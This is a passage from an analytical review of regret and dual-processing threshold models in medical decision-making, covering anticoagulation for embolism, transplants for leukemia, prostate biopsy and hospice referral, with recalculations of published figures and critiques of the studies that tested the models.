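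They claim that physicians who accept some regret wait for a higher probability of disease before ordering tests than expected utility predicts. The table shows how this could happen with a doctor who tolerates one death per 100 and does nothing until inaction would exceed that limit. She starts scanning at a 5.7% probability of disease instead of 1.6%.

Overtesting is harder to explain. Djulbegovic and Hozo (2006) suggest that physicians may test too much because (1 − S)·B is usually larger than F·H. This makes the regret of testing lowest for patients who probably don't have the disease, so a doctor can easily tolerate scanning them. If a patient has a 1% chance of embolism, the expected regret of scanning is 0.27 deaths per 100, which a doctor with an Rg0 of 1 can tolerate. But she can also tolerate the expected regret of doing nothing, which is 0.18. She can accept the unnecessary scan,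 but her tolerance gives her no reason to order it. With a single Rg0, no doctor has to choose a worse option to stay within her limit. Hozo and Djulbegovic (2008) add that physicians overtest when their regret about wrong decisions is extremely small. But the doctor with an Rg0 of 0.2 cannot tolerate scanning at all, so overtesting must have another cause, such as minding a missed clot more than a false alarm.

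In 2009 the psychologist Michael DeKay published a comment titled *Physicians' Anticipated Regret and Diagnostic Testing*. Hozo and Djulbegovic (2009) replied with an article on whether insisting on expected utility would lead doctors to order more tests. It would for the doctor who waits until the chance of embolism reaches 5.7%, because expected utility would have her scan everyone from 1.6% upward. The extra scans would be worth doing, because for patients with a 4% chance of embolism, scanning lowers the expected regret from 0.70 to 0.31 deaths per 100.

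A doctor's own tolerance is a weak standard for judging whether her testing is rational. With separate tolerances that nobody has measured, almost any pattern of testing meets that standard, including scanning everybody. The patient, who suffers the missed clot or the needless bleed, may also be unwilling to accept the losses the doctor tolerates.

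## The dual-processing threshold

Regret models do not specify how much weight a doctor's feelings have relative to the evidence. In 2012 Djulbegovic and colleagues proposed a formula for this based on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive, emotional (type 1) processes from slow, deliberate, calculating (type 2) processes. Their model treats a decision as a weighted average of the two. The treatment threshold moves above or below the expected-utility threshold, H/(B + H), depending on what the doctor feels and how much she relies on it.

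### Mukherjee's dual system model

The formula adapts a model of gambling choices that Kanchan Mukherjee published in 2010 as *A dual system model of preferences under risk*. Mukherjee gives each option a single value:

value = γ × (plain average of the felt values of the possible outcomes) + (1 − γ) × (expected utility)

The plain average represents type 1 processes and gives every possible outcome the same weight, however unlikely. Expected utility represents type 2 processes and uses the true probabilities. The weight γ (gamma) runs from 0 for pure calculation to 1 for pure intuition.

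Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing, and felt values are the same as dollars. The expected value is $1, and the plain average of the two payoffs is $50. With a γ of 0.1, the ticket is worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = $5.90. If the chance of winning is 99%, the plain average is still $50, and the ticket is worth $94.10, less than its expected value of $99. The model therefore reproduces the familiar pattern of people overpaying for long shots and undervaluing near certainties.

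The equal weights come from experiments by the psychologists Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich. When something aroused strong feelings, people responded to whether it was present but hardly to its amount. Schneider (2018), in *A Dual System Model of Risk and Time Preferences*, cites another of their experiments, in which people with strong feelings still took probabilities into account but exaggerated small ones and played down large ones more than usual.

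Mukherjee expected γ to be higher when outcomes arouse strong feelings, when people decide for themselves and when they are short of time. Djulbegovic and colleagues add missing information and the memory of a very bad outcome to this list, and note that many of these conditions are typical of medicine. Seeing the figures for benefits and harms side by side should lower γ. Scarffe's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Supporting preventative medicine decisions*, extends the medical model to include cultural worldviews.

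Djulbegovic and colleagues also count well-practiced habits as type 1. A doctor who applies a guideline automatically is therefore using a type 1 process, even if experts derived the guideline by careful calculation. The formula cannot represent her decision, because its type 1 part always ignores probability, while the guideline may recommend treatment when the probability of disease is above 20%.

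### Deriving the threshold

Djulbegovic and colleagues use regret as the felt value of each outcome. Let B1 and H1 be the benefit and harm that the doctor feels, and B2 and H2 the measured ones. The regret of treating is either H1 or zero, so its plain average is H1/2. The plain average for not treating is B1/2. Regret counts against an option, so the values are

V(treat) = −γ·H1/2 + (1 − γ)·[p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2]

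V(do not treat) = −γ·B1/2 + (1 − γ)·[p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4]

At the threshold the two are equal. Putting the type 2 terms on the left and the type 1 terms on the right gives

(1 − γ)·[p·B2 − (1 − p)·H2] = γ·(H1 − B1)/2

The left side is the calculated advantage of treating, and the right side is the felt advantage of not treating. Dividing by (1 − γ) and multiplying out the bracket gives

p·(B2 + H2) − H2 = [γ/(2(1 − γ))]·(H1 − B1)

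p = H2/(B2 + H2) + [γ/(2(1 − γ))]·(H1 − B1)/(B2 + H2)

The threshold is the expected utility threshold plus a shift that comes from the doctor's feelings. Djulbegovic and colleagues publish it as a product:

p = [1/(1 + B2/H2)]·[1 + (γ/(2(1 − γ)))·(H1/H2)·(1 − B1/H1)]

The two forms are equivalent because (H1/H2)·(1 − B1/H1) equals (H1 − B1)/H2, and multiplying this by H2/(B2 + H2) gives (H1 − B1)/(B2 + H2).

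Mukherjee's formula also multiplies the type 2 part by a scaling constant that converts between felt and measured units. Djulbegovic and colleagues set this constant to 1, which assumes that a doctor's feelings are already in the same units as the trial results.

### Embolism at 96.6%

Djulbegovic and colleagues apply the formula to a doctor whose last patient with an embolism bled badly. She doesn't have the figures at hand, and she feels that the harms of anticoagulants are larger than the benefits "by 10%". With a γ of 0.77 and the worst-case figures for embolism, her threshold is

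0.222 + [0.77/(2 × 0.23)] × 0.10/0.225 = 0.966

or 96.6%, which would fit the advice to wait for 95%.

The calculation treats the 10% as an absolute difference of ten deaths per 100 patients. If her felt benefit equals the measured benefit of 17.5, her felt harm is 27.5, which is 5.5 times the measured harm and 57% more than the felt benefit. If she instead felt that the harm was 10% larger than the benefit in relative terms (19.25 against 17.5), her threshold would be 35%, and she would need a γ of 0.95 to reach the experts' figure.

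The table shows how the threshold changes with γ for three doctors, all with the worst-case measured figures. The third doctor's felt values equal the measured ones.

| γ | Felt harm larger by 10 | Felt benefit larger by 10 | Feelings match the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 0.25 | 29.6% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| 0.5 | 44.4% | 0% | below 0% |
| 0.7 | 74.1% | below 0% | below 0% |
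| 0.77 | 96.6% | below 0% | below 0% |
| 0.78 | above 100% | below 0% | below 0% |

The dual-processing model explains the 95% threshold with much less distortion than the commission weight, which had to be about 66 to offset a 95% probability of disease. The type 1 part of the model always treats disease and no disease as equally likely, so a moderate exaggeration of the harm is enough. For the typical patient, whose measured harm is 0.37, the same γ and the same difference give a threshold of 75%, and a γ of 0.81 gives 95%. But she would then have to feel a harm of about 32.5, nearly 90 times the real one.

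The third doctor intuitively judges benefit and harm accurately, yet her threshold falls as she relies more on intuition, and above a γ of 0.44 she treats everybody. Her intuition doesn't account for the probability of disease, which amounts to assuming even odds, and at even odds treating is much better.

Djulbegovic and colleagues worry that strict use of expected utility would greatly increase wasteful care, because most approved treatments do far more good than harm and therefore have very low thresholds. They suggest that intuition can correct this, but in their formula it raises the threshold only for doctors who feel that the harm is larger than the benefit, and lowers it further for everyone else. Waste is also largely a matter of cost, which can go into the calculation directly, as it did for preventive anticoagulants.

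### Pinning down γ

Many combinations of γ and the felt difference (H1 − B1) produce a 95% threshold. The difference can be one death per 100 with a γ of 0.97, ten with 0.77 or 30 with 0.52. A doctor's threshold determines only the product of (H1 − B1) and γ/(1 − γ), so it cannot show whether she has strong feelings that she mostly overrides or mild ones that she follows. Without a separate measure of γ, the model can fit any doctor's threshold.

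Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, suggest thinking of γ as the relative distance between the expected utility threshold and the threshold H1/(B1 + H1) that comes from a doctor's regret ratings:

γ = |expected utility threshold − regret threshold|/expected utility threshold

with a maximum of 1. This measures how far feeling and calculation disagree, which is different from how much the doctor relies on feeling. Someone who decides purely on instinct gets a γ of 0 if her instinct happens to agree with the data. And if the expected utility threshold is low, γ is almost always 1. For a typical patient with a possible clot, any regret threshold above 3.2% has that effect, and the formula does not work at 1.

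Schneider, who studies choices about money, treats the weight on type 2 processes as a fairly fixed trait, a person's "cognitive type". In several studies he cites, people with higher cognitive skills made choices closer to risk-neutral, and people who had to hold something in memory while choosing made less risk-neutral choices. Another study found no link between risk preferences and cognitive skills. Researchers could measure doctors' γ with similar methods, independently of their thresholds. In the 2014 vignette study, Djulbegovic and colleagues instead estimated γ from doctors' answers about treatment.

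Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012) regard the formula as only a semi-quantitative description, because intuition relies on a rough sense of the situation and, if it involves figures at all, probably round ones such as 1, 2, 5 and 10. Their caution is sensible, since raising γ from 0.5 to 0.78 moves the first doctor in the table from a threshold of 44% to never treating without certainty. Studies still need to test whether doctors who feel that harm outweighs benefit have higher thresholds than expected utility recommends, and whether the gap grows with γ.

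### A transplant for leukemia

The paper's other example is acute myeloid leukemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. After chemotherapy brings the disease into remission, the doctor can recommend a stem cell transplant from a donor, more chemotherapy, or a transplant of the patient's own stem cells. At four years, 53% of patients with a donor transplant were alive and free of leukemia, compared with 41% of patients given either of the other treatments. But 19% of the donor transplant patients died of the treatment, compared with 3% of the others. From these differences, Djulbegovic and colleagues set B2 at 12 and H2 at 16, so the calculated threshold for p, the probability that the leukemia will return, is 16/28 = 57.1%.

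They then imagine a doctor whose patient has recently died during a transplant. She feels the harm as twice the measured one, so H1 is 32 and B1 is still 12. Her threshold is

57.1% + [γ/(2(1 − γ))] × 20/28

which reaches 100% at a γ of about 0.55. Above that she never recommends a transplant. Another doctor has had good results and feels the harm as half the measured one, so H1 is 8. His threshold falls with γ and reaches zero at about 0.89, when he recommends a transplant to everyone.

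The first doctor's threshold changes faster with γ than the second's, because the first doctor's doubled harm is 20 points above the felt benefit, while the second's halved harm is only four points below it. At a γ of 0.5, the first doctor's threshold is 93% and the second's is 50%.

The starting figures are doubtful, though. The 12-point gain in leukemia-free survival is already net of transplant deaths. It is also an average over everyone in the study, but B should be the gain for patients who would otherwise relapse. Without a donor transplant, about 56% of patients relapsed (100 − 41 − 3). If the other 44% lose 16 points, these patients must gain 34 for the average gain to be 12. The threshold is then 16/(34 + 16) = 32%. Doubling the felt harm to 32 would still leave it below the felt benefit of 34, so the bereaved doctor's threshold would go down.

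### Direction, scale and range

The direction of the shift depends only on whether H1 is larger than B1, while both γ and the size of the felt values affect how far the threshold moves. As a result, a doctor who is more pessimistic about a drug than the data, but still feels that it does more good than harm, has a lower treatment threshold than the data alone would give. Suppose a doctor feels the benefit of anticoagulants as 12 and the harm as 10. Her ratio of benefit to harm is 1.2, compared with a measured 3.5, and her regret threshold is 10/22 = 45%. At a γ of 0.5, the formula gives a threshold of 17.8%, although one would expect a mix of intuition and calculation to fall between the 22% based on the data and her 45%. This happens because her intuition ignores the probability and treats the odds as even. At even odds she would treat, since she feels the benefit is larger than the harm,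 so her intuition makes her more willing to treat than the data alone would.

The threshold also depends on the size of the felt benefit and harm, not only on their ratio. At a γ of 0.5, a felt benefit of 17.5 and a felt harm of 27.5 give an embolism threshold of 44%, and doubling both raises it to 67%. Tsalatsanis and colleagues take B1 and H1 from the two regret ratings, although only the ratio of those ratings was supposed to matter. The formula then adds a rating of regret to a number of deaths. Mukherjee's scaling constant could convert one into the other, but somebody would have to measure it.

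Strong feelings can push the calculated threshold below zero or above 100%. Djulbegovic and colleagues interpret a threshold below zero as always treating, and one above 100% as never treating or treating only when certain. Tsalatsanis and colleagues cap the threshold at 100% but set no minimum of zero. Under Mukherjee's rule, the plain average excludes outcomes that cannot happen. When a patient certainly has a clot, treatment cannot be needless, so only the regret of not treating remains. The doctor with a γ of 0.78 therefore withholds anticoagulants from a patient who is 99.9% likely to have a clot but gives them at 100%. Such a jump is implausible for a doctor who can distinguish a 50% probability from a 90% one.

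When γ is 1, the probability of disease no longer affects the decision, so the formula divides by zero and gives no threshold. The doctor treats if and only if B1 is larger than H1. This is minimax regret with felt losses in place of measured ones, and it has the same weakness with rare diseases, since it can recommend treatment however unlikely the disease is.

Equal weights also make the threshold depend on how the doctor lists the possibilities. If she divides "no clot" into pneumonia and a strained muscle, treating is a mistake in two of three conditions, so the average regret of treating is two-thirds of H1 instead of half. With felt values of 17.5 and 27.5 and a γ of 0.5, the threshold rises from 44% to 78%, although nothing about the patient has changed.

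Schneider objects that Mukherjee's model violates first-order stochastic dominance, the principle that an option should not become worse when some of its outcomes improve and the rest stay the same. Compare a coin toss for $100 or nothing with a gamble that pays $100 half the time, $1 in 1% of cases and nothing in the other 49%. The second gamble is slightly better, but the plain average of its outcomes is $33.67 instead of $50, so under the model anyone with a γ above about 0.001 prefers the coin toss. Djulbegovic and colleagues see this feature as a strength, because people do make this kind of mistake when the dominance is not obvious. That is a good defense of the model as a description of behavior, but it gives doctors no reason to follow the formula.

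Schneider solves this by letting type 1 processes distort probabilities instead of ignoring them. In his illustrations, the weight on the better outcome is w(p) = exp(−√(−ln p)), which exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. The worse outcome gets the remaining weight. Applying this to the embolism example, with felt values of 17.5 and 27.5 and a γ of 0.77, gives a threshold of about 62% instead of 96.6%. The threshold also stays between 0 and 100%, and even a doctor who relies entirely on intuition has one, at about 73%. The explanation of the 95% advice therefore depends on intuition ignoring probability completely, a stronger assumption than the experiments on strong feelings support.

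### Adding a diagnostic test

Tsalatsanis and colleagues extended the model to a doctor who can order a test. S and F are again the shares of ill and healthy patients whom the test flags. The test itself also does harm, T1 as felt and T2 as measured. In the type 1 part, testing has four results (a correct positive, a false alarm, a missed case and a correct negative), each with a weight of one-quarter. The average regret is (H1 + B1)/4, however accurate the test is. This is halfway between the regret of treating and of not treating, so a doctor using intuition alone would never rank testing first.

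Setting the values equal in pairs gives the model's versions of Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, for starting to test and for treating without a test:

testing threshold = {F·H2 + T2 + [γ/(4(1 − γ))]·(H1 − B1 + 4·T1)}/(S·B2 + F·H2)

treatment threshold = {(1 − F)·H2 − T2 + [γ/(4(1 − γ))]·(H1 − B1 − 4·T1)}/((1 − S)·B2 + (1 − F)·H2)

The testing threshold is higher than under expected utility if H1 + 4·T1 is larger than B1, and lower if H1 + 4·T1 is smaller than B1. The paper mistakenly prints "larger" in both cases. The treatment threshold is higher than under expected utility if H1 is larger than B1 + 4·T1.

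In the hypothetical embolism example, the doctor should, under expected utility, scan patients whose probability of embolism is between 1.6% and 73.1%. If her felt harm exceeds her felt benefit by ten and γ is 0.5, she starts scanning at 17% and never treats without a scan. A γ of 0.36 is enough to produce a treatment threshold of 95%, whereas γ must be 0.77 when no scan is available. If the experts were thinking of patients who could still be scanned, a much smaller role for intuition would explain their advice.

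The paper's example is a 66-year-old man who may have prostate cancer. His doctor can wait, take a biopsy, or remove the prostate without one. Surgery improves survival by up to 10 percentage points but kills 0.4% of patients. A biopsy kills 0.09% of patients, detects 86% of cancers, and is negative in 94% of men without cancer. The table compares the expected utility thresholds reported in the paper with those calculated from its formulas.

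| Harm of surgery that counts | Testing, printed | Testing, recalculated | Treatment, printed | Treatment, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death only (H2 = 0.4) | 0% | 1.3% | 21% | 16.1% |
| Erectile dysfunction (H2 = 37) | 21% | 21.3% | 49% | 95.9% |
| Death, plus erectile dysfunction at a tenth of a death (H2 = 4.1) | not given | 3.8% | not given | 71.6% |

The figures in the first row leave out the biopsy's risk of death. The 49% in the second row doesn't follow from the formula.

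Tsalatsanis and colleagues argue that expected utility fails because no doctor or patient would accept biopsies at the slightest suspicion and surgery at a 21% probability of cancer. But the first row ignores every harm except death, and the second treats erectile dysfunction as being as bad as death. The last row is a rough attempt at a more reasonable calculation, using an invented weight of one-tenth. Operating without a biopsy then requires a 72% probability of cancer. This result depends heavily on the weight, but patients could supply their own, and expected utility can include it.

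They compare the calculated thresholds with a guideline under which, by their reckoning, a biopsy is appropriate above 48%. They derived this figure from a Gleason score of 8 or higher. A Gleason score describes how abnormal the cancer looks under a microscope, and it is a poor guide to when to do a biopsy because pathologists usually assign it from biopsy tissue.

The dual-processing model is supposed to do better by adding the patient's feelings. Using erectile dysfunction as the harm of surgery, Tsalatsanis and colleagues read off thresholds of 40% for a biopsy and 90% for surgery for a man who feels that harm as eight times the benefit and the biopsy as harmless. For a man who feels the benefit as eight times the harm, a biopsy is tolerable at any probability and the threshold for surgery is 60%. The 90% must be wrong, because by their own rule the first man's threshold is higher than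 the expected utility threshold of 95.9%.

If the man also feels that the biopsy is harmful, his treatment threshold can fall below his testing threshold, and he prefers going straight to surgery over having a biopsy. Tsalatsanis and colleagues say that this happens in urology. Expected utility also allows it whenever a test does too much harm for the information it provides, although they say it does not. With their survival figures, it would happen if the biopsy killed more than 0.31% of patients.

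Their paper also concludes that doctors need not worry about false positives, because a test's accuracy does not affect the thresholds. This misreads the formulas. Accuracy does not affect whether feelings raise or lower a threshold, but it does affect the threshold itself. With erectile dysfunction as the harm, and no influence from feelings, the testing threshold is 21% for a biopsy that correctly clears 94% of healthy men. It would be 69% for a biopsy that clears only half of them. The error matters because Tsalatsanis and colleagues apply the conclusion to official advice against annual electrocardiograms for low-risk patients, which is based on the harm from false positives.

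### Whether there are two kinds of thinking

Psychologists disagree about how type 1 and type 2 processes interact. In parallel-competitive theories, both run at the same time and compete for control. In default-interventionist theories, type 1 processes quickly produce an answer, which type 2 processes may or may not correct. In one version, the "toggle" model, people switch between the two.

Djulbegovic and colleagues claim to reconcile the two groups of theories. Mukherjee's average is parallel because both kinds of process contribute to every decision. The threshold then turns the average into a yes-or-no choice, and either kind of process can determine that choice if γ is high or low enough. Limiting γ to 0 and 1 can represent toggling between the two kinds.

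That is more a shared notation for the two theories than a reconciliation of them. If γ can only be 0 or 1, the threshold formula is unnecessary, because the doctor either uses the expected utility threshold or compares B1 with H1. The two theories also make different predictions. Suppose a group of doctors feel that anticoagulants do more harm than good, and a patient has a 60% chance of embolism. If each doctor blends the two processes with a γ of 0.77, the threshold is 96.6% and none of them treats. If each relies on intuition 77% of the time and on calculation otherwise, about 23% of them treat. Anyone using the model has to choose between these accounts. The embolism example uses the blended one, in which the processes lie on a continuum, although the 2012 paper notes that the literature is moving away from that view.

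Averaging also weakens the case for two processes. Diederich (2023), in *A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices*, writes that models like Mukherjee's combine two separate values in a way that makes "the notion of two systems questionable". These models also leave out timing, even though speed is supposed to be the main difference between the processes. Speed alone is a poor guide to which process someone used, because people take longer over difficult choices with either one.

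In Diederich's alternative, a preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to trigger a choice. In the serial version, type 1 processes drive the preference at first, and type 2 processes then continue from the point it has reached. People who are short of time act on a weaker preference, so more of them choose before the second stage begins. The model predicts both choices and response times, and Diederich fits serial and parallel versions to published data. A medical version could be used to test whether doctors who decide quickly have thresholds further from expected utility. The 2012 formula cannot be used for this without an extra assumption about time.

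Others doubt that the distinction between fast and slow thinking explains medical errors. Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, argues that errors come from both kinds of thinking, and that doctors make them because they lack access to the right knowledge, not because they process it badly. On this view, whether a doctor thinks quickly or slowly depends on the kind of knowledge she retrieves, and the two processes are not essential to diagnosis.

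If this is also true of treatment, a doctor's mistaken beliefs could explain a high threshold without γ. A doctor who overestimated deaths from bleeding eightfold, as the tuberculosis doctors did for their drugs, would put the worst-case harm of anticoagulants at 40 instead of 5. Her threshold under ordinary expected utility would then be 40/57.5 = 70%. Showing her the correct figure should bring the threshold back to 22%. If it stayed high after she accepted the figure, that would be evidence for something like the dual-processing model.

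## How well the models predict choices

Showing doctors the correct figures and then asking whether they would treat would help to separate mistaken beliefs from strong feelings. A 2014 survey by Djulbegovic and colleagues came close to this. It compared the expected utility, regret and dual-processing thresholds, and they wrote that no one had tested any of the three against what doctors do.

### Six cases and 41 participants

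The researchers emailed the survey to doctors at the University of South Florida and members of an evidence-based medicine discussion group, and closed it after 41 people answered. Two were not practicing physicians, but excluding them made no significant difference. Of all respondents, 38 had treated pulmonary embolism, 16 had treated acute myeloid leukemia, and 29 said they understood the formal principles of decision analysis.

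Participants first quickly estimated the benefits and harms of treating each disease. They then read three cases of each disease, with the order of the diseases and of the high- and low-threshold cases randomized. Each case gave the benefits and harms of treatment, and no further tests were available. The instructions before the first case of each disease gave the probability above which expected utility recommends treating. For every case, participants used the two scales described earlier to rate how much they would regret each error, then said whether they would treat.

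The table shows the cases. The regret threshold is the one implied by the median ratio of felt benefit to felt harm.

| Case | Probability | Measured B/H | Expected utility threshold | Median regret threshold | Would treat, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, base case | 50% | 3 | 25% | 24% | 40 |
| Embolism, low bleeding risk | 50% | 10 | 9% | 16% | 41 |
| Embolism, high bleeding risk | 50% | 1 | 50% | 51% | 16 |
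| Leukemia, base case | 50% | 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 27 |
| Leukemia, low relapse risk | 33% | 2 | 33% | 34% | 36 |
| Leukemia, high relapse risk | 75% | 0.33 | 75% | 67% | 8 |

More doctors treated when the benefit was larger relative to the harm, as all the models would predict. The difference from the base case was significant except for embolism with a low bleeding risk, where nearly all doctors already treated in the base case.

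Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that doctors appear to act on a threshold. But a threshold is a probability, and they never varied the probability while keeping the benefit and harm the same. It was 50% in all three embolism cases. In the leukemia cases it changed together with the harm, and relapse risk was described as low or high, without a number. They also asked doctors who refused to treat what probability would make them treat, which is the most direct measure of a threshold, but did not report the answers in the article.

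### How the three models scored

Djulbegovic and colleagues counted a model as matching a doctor's choice if the doctor treated when the probability was at or above the model's threshold, or did not treat when it was below. The expected utility threshold was the same for every doctor. The regret threshold came from each doctor's own ratings, and the dual-processing threshold combined the two.

| Decisions that agree with the model, of 41 | Expected utility | Regret | Dual-processing |
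|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, base case | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Embolism, low bleeding risk | 41 | 37 | 30 |
| Embolism, high bleeding risk | 16 | 31 | 30 |
| Leukemia, base case | 27 | 33 | 35 |
| Leukemia, low relapse risk | 36 | 23 | 33 |
| Leukemia, high relapse risk | 8 | 25 | 40 |
| All 246 decisions | 168 (68%) | 187 (76%) | 208 (85%) |

The article compares the models using odds ratios, which divide one model's odds of agreeing with a decision by another's. It reports 1.75 for dual-processing against expected utility and 2.61 for dual-processing against regret, but these two figures are swapped. The confidence interval printed with 1.75 (1.67 to 4.08) is centered on 2.61, and the one printed with 2.61 (1.11 to 2.77) is centered on 1.75. Odds ratios calculated from the table's totals are also about 2.5 against expected utility and 1.7 against regret. The dual-processing model therefore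 beat expected utility by more than the article reports, and regret by less. The regret model's advantage over expected utility was of borderline statistical significance (odds ratio 1.49, p = 0.056).

Expected utility's score has bigger problems, because Djulbegovic and colleagues must have scored it as recommending treatment in all six cases. In each case, the number of decisions counted as agreeing with it equals the number of doctors who treated. But in three cases the probability is at the threshold, apart from rounding, so expected utility favors neither option. In the leukemia base case, the probability is 50% and the threshold is 67%, so it recommends against treatment, and only 14 doctors agreed with it, not the 27 counted.

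That leaves three cases in which expected utility makes a definite prediction. In those cases, it matches 95 of the 123 decisions, compared with 108 for the regret model and 105 for the dual-processing model. Both alternatives still do better than expected utility, but the dual-processing model no longer does better than the regret model.

The scoring mistake also hides the best evidence against expected utility. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that doctors were not simply miscalculating, because they had been told the right threshold and still did not follow it. Only the leukemia base case clearly supports this argument. In that case, two-thirds of the doctors would treat at a probability below the threshold they had been given, but the scoring counts them as agreeing with expected utility.

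### What the dual-processing score measures

In the dual-processing model, a doctor's feelings shift the threshold away from the expected utility one. In the three cases where the probability equals the expected utility threshold, any shift decides the prediction, so the model predicts treatment when the felt benefit is larger and no treatment when the felt harm is larger, whatever the value of γ.

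The same is true of the other two embolism cases, because Djulbegovic and colleagues calculated γ from the relative distance between the regret and expected utility thresholds. A doctor who feels that the harm of anticoagulants is larger than their benefit has a regret threshold above 50%. That is more than twice the expected utility threshold of 25% or 9%, so her γ is at its maximum of 1 and she decides on feeling alone.

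The leukemia base case is the only one in which γ can change the prediction. It is also the only one in which it matters that felt and measured harms have different units, and the article does not explain how they were put on one scale.

So the survey mostly tested a much simpler rule: treat if not treating would cause more regret than treating needlessly. The regret threshold gives the same rule when the probability of disease is 50%. The rule agrees with about 212 of the 246 decisions, based on adding the regret model's counts for the four cases at 50% to the dual-processing model's counts for the other two. The exact number depends on how many doctors rated the two regrets equally. The published count for the dual-processing model is lower, at 208, even though that model also uses γ, measured benefits and harms, and the probability of disease.

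The regret and dual-processing models should therefore make the same predictions about embolism, except for doctors with equal ratings. But the published counts differ, by as much as 37 to 30 when the bleeding risk is low, and the reason is unclear.

The simple rule could succeed even if doctors do consider probability, because at 50% expected utility also recommends comparing benefit with harm. In the two leukemia cases without a stated probability, doctors had to guess it, and 25 of the 41 had never treated the disease. Under expected utility, a doctor who assumed a 50% chance of relapse throughout would treat the patient with a low relapse risk and not the one with a high risk, as most doctors did.

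Doctors also rated their regret just before deciding whether to treat, so high agreement may only mean that they answered two similar questions consistently. Using individual ratings has another advantage over expected utility, which makes one prediction for everybody. This advantage is smaller than it might seem, because a single prediction for each case, the majority's choice, would have matched 202 decisions.

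### No sign of a 95% threshold for embolism

The survey is more informative about the puzzle the models were meant to solve. If doctors wait to treat until an embolism is 95% likely, almost none would treat at 50%. But in the base case, where the benefit of treatment is three times the harm, 40 of 41 said they would treat at 50%. The median doctor's ratings give a threshold of 24%, close to the 25% from expected utility.

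The instructions may have influenced this result, but doctors' quick estimates before reading any cases had a median benefit-to-harm ratio of 3, which also implies a threshold of 25%. The lowest ratio was 0.6, which implies a threshold of 63%. No doctor's ratings implied a threshold of 95% except when the risk of bleeding was high, and the median threshold in that situation was still 51%.

The doctors answered questions about imaginary patients, and real bleeding might make them more cautious. Many came from a group interested in evidence-based medicine. Still, their answers are more direct evidence about embolism than the published advice behind the 95% figure, and they suggest that the gap the models were built to explain may be much smaller than thought. Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude instead from the same answers that low thresholds encourage overtreatment, since half of the patients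 in the base case would get anticoagulants without having a clot.

### Choosing hospice

The first tests with real patients used the regret threshold for hospice referral. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and Djulbegovic (2015) interviewed 134 terminally ill patients who had to choose between hospice and continuing treatment aimed at their disease. As in the 2011 hospice model, the researchers compared each patient's regret threshold with the probability of death within six months to determine which option to recommend. This time they estimated the probability with a prognostic model based on the Palliative Performance Scale, which rates how well a patient is functioning.

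| | Agreed with the model | Disagreed | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference just after the interview, 134 patients | 111 (83%) | 6 (4%) | 17 (13%) |
| Choice one month later, 111 patients | 59 (53%) | 39 (35%) | 13 (12%) |

The association between the model's recommendations and patients' responses fell from 0.84 for what patients said they wanted to 0.21 for what they chose (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1). Tsalatsanis and colleagues conclude that the model strongly predicts what patients think they want and moderately predicts what they choose. The strong result for stated preferences is less impressive than it sounds, because the recommendations were based on ratings the same patients had given a few minutes earlier.

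The journal article that followed, *Eliciting regret improves decision making at the end of life* (Djulbegovic, Tsalatsanis and colleagues, 2016), reports a better result. The study enrolled 178 patients, who came from Moffitt Cancer Center and Tampa General Hospital, according to the Journal of Clinical Pathways. Of these patients, 151 (85%) agreed with the model's recommendation, and the model predicted the actual choices of 128 (72%).

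The extra patients do not easily explain the rise from 53% to 72%. The 134 patients were probably among the 178, since the method was the same and the researchers were largely the same. In that case, even if all 44 new patients and all 23 who had not been contacted after a month chose as predicted, there would be only 126 correct predictions, and 72% of 178 is about 128. The rest must have come from patients first counted as unsure or as disagreeing. A longer follow-up or a different definition of "actual choice" could account for this.

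Whether 72% is good depends on how many patients chose hospice. If 70% did, recommending hospice to everybody would have done about as well. Djulbegovic and colleagues also found that patients had a close to 98% chance of choosing hospice if they were already inclined toward it and the model predicted they would choose it. Age, gender, race, education and pain made no difference. But patients who already want hospice are likely to choose it anyway, so the 98% reflects their own inclination as well as the model's contribution.

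They conclude that eliciting regret is descriptively and prescriptively valid, meaning that it both predicts choices and improves them. But agreement with a recommendation is not evidence that the recommendation was good. Showing that the interview improves choices would require comparing patients who had it with similar patients who did not, to see, for example, whether they or their families later regretted the choice less.

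These results also do not favor regret over expected utility, since the two give the same threshold when they use the same ratings. The hospice studies support asking patients how bad each mistake would be, a practice that follows from both theories.

### How much regret patients accept

After terminally ill patients learned their estimated life expectancy, the same researchers also asked them how much regret they would tolerate from wrongly accepting hospice or wrongly continuing treatment. They reported first on 24 patients (Tsalatsanis, Djulbegovic and Hozo (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Acceptable Regret Model of Medical Decision-Making*) and later on 48 (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and Djulbegovic (2017), in *Acceptable regret model in the end-of-life setting*).

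The median patient could tolerate a wrong referral to hospice only if the probability of death was above 96% (95% confidence interval 94 to 98%), and could tolerate unnecessary treatment only if that probability was below 2.5% (0.3 to 5%). In the earlier notation, r_h is 4% and r_b is 2.5%.

Tsalatsanis and colleagues take this as support for the acceptable regret hypothesis, and suggest that needing so much certainty may be why decisions at the end of life are so difficult. But the hypothesis predicts little about those decisions, because the median patient can accept neither option between 2.5% and 96%, and most patients choosing between hospice and treatment probably fall in that range. They have to choose anyway, so their choices must depend on something other than these limits. The researchers measured the tolerances in interviews but did not test whether they predicted what patients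 did.

The 96% is the point at which patients could live with a mistake, not the point at which they would choose hospice, so it should not be connected with the 95% in the advice on embolism. In the larger hospice study, 85% of patients agreed with recommendations based on ordinary regret thresholds.

Patients' answers did not depend on the probability of death they had been given. The model requires this because it treats r_b and r_h as fixed tolerances, but the same result could occur if people name a very small number when asked about tolerating mistakes, regardless of the details. Patients' tolerance for the two errors was similar, averaging 1.52 for wrong referral and 2.10 for unnecessary treatment (p = 0.68). This does not support a large commission weight, but the answers varied too widely for a sample of 48 patients to rule out a moderate one.

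### Doctors who are prone to regret

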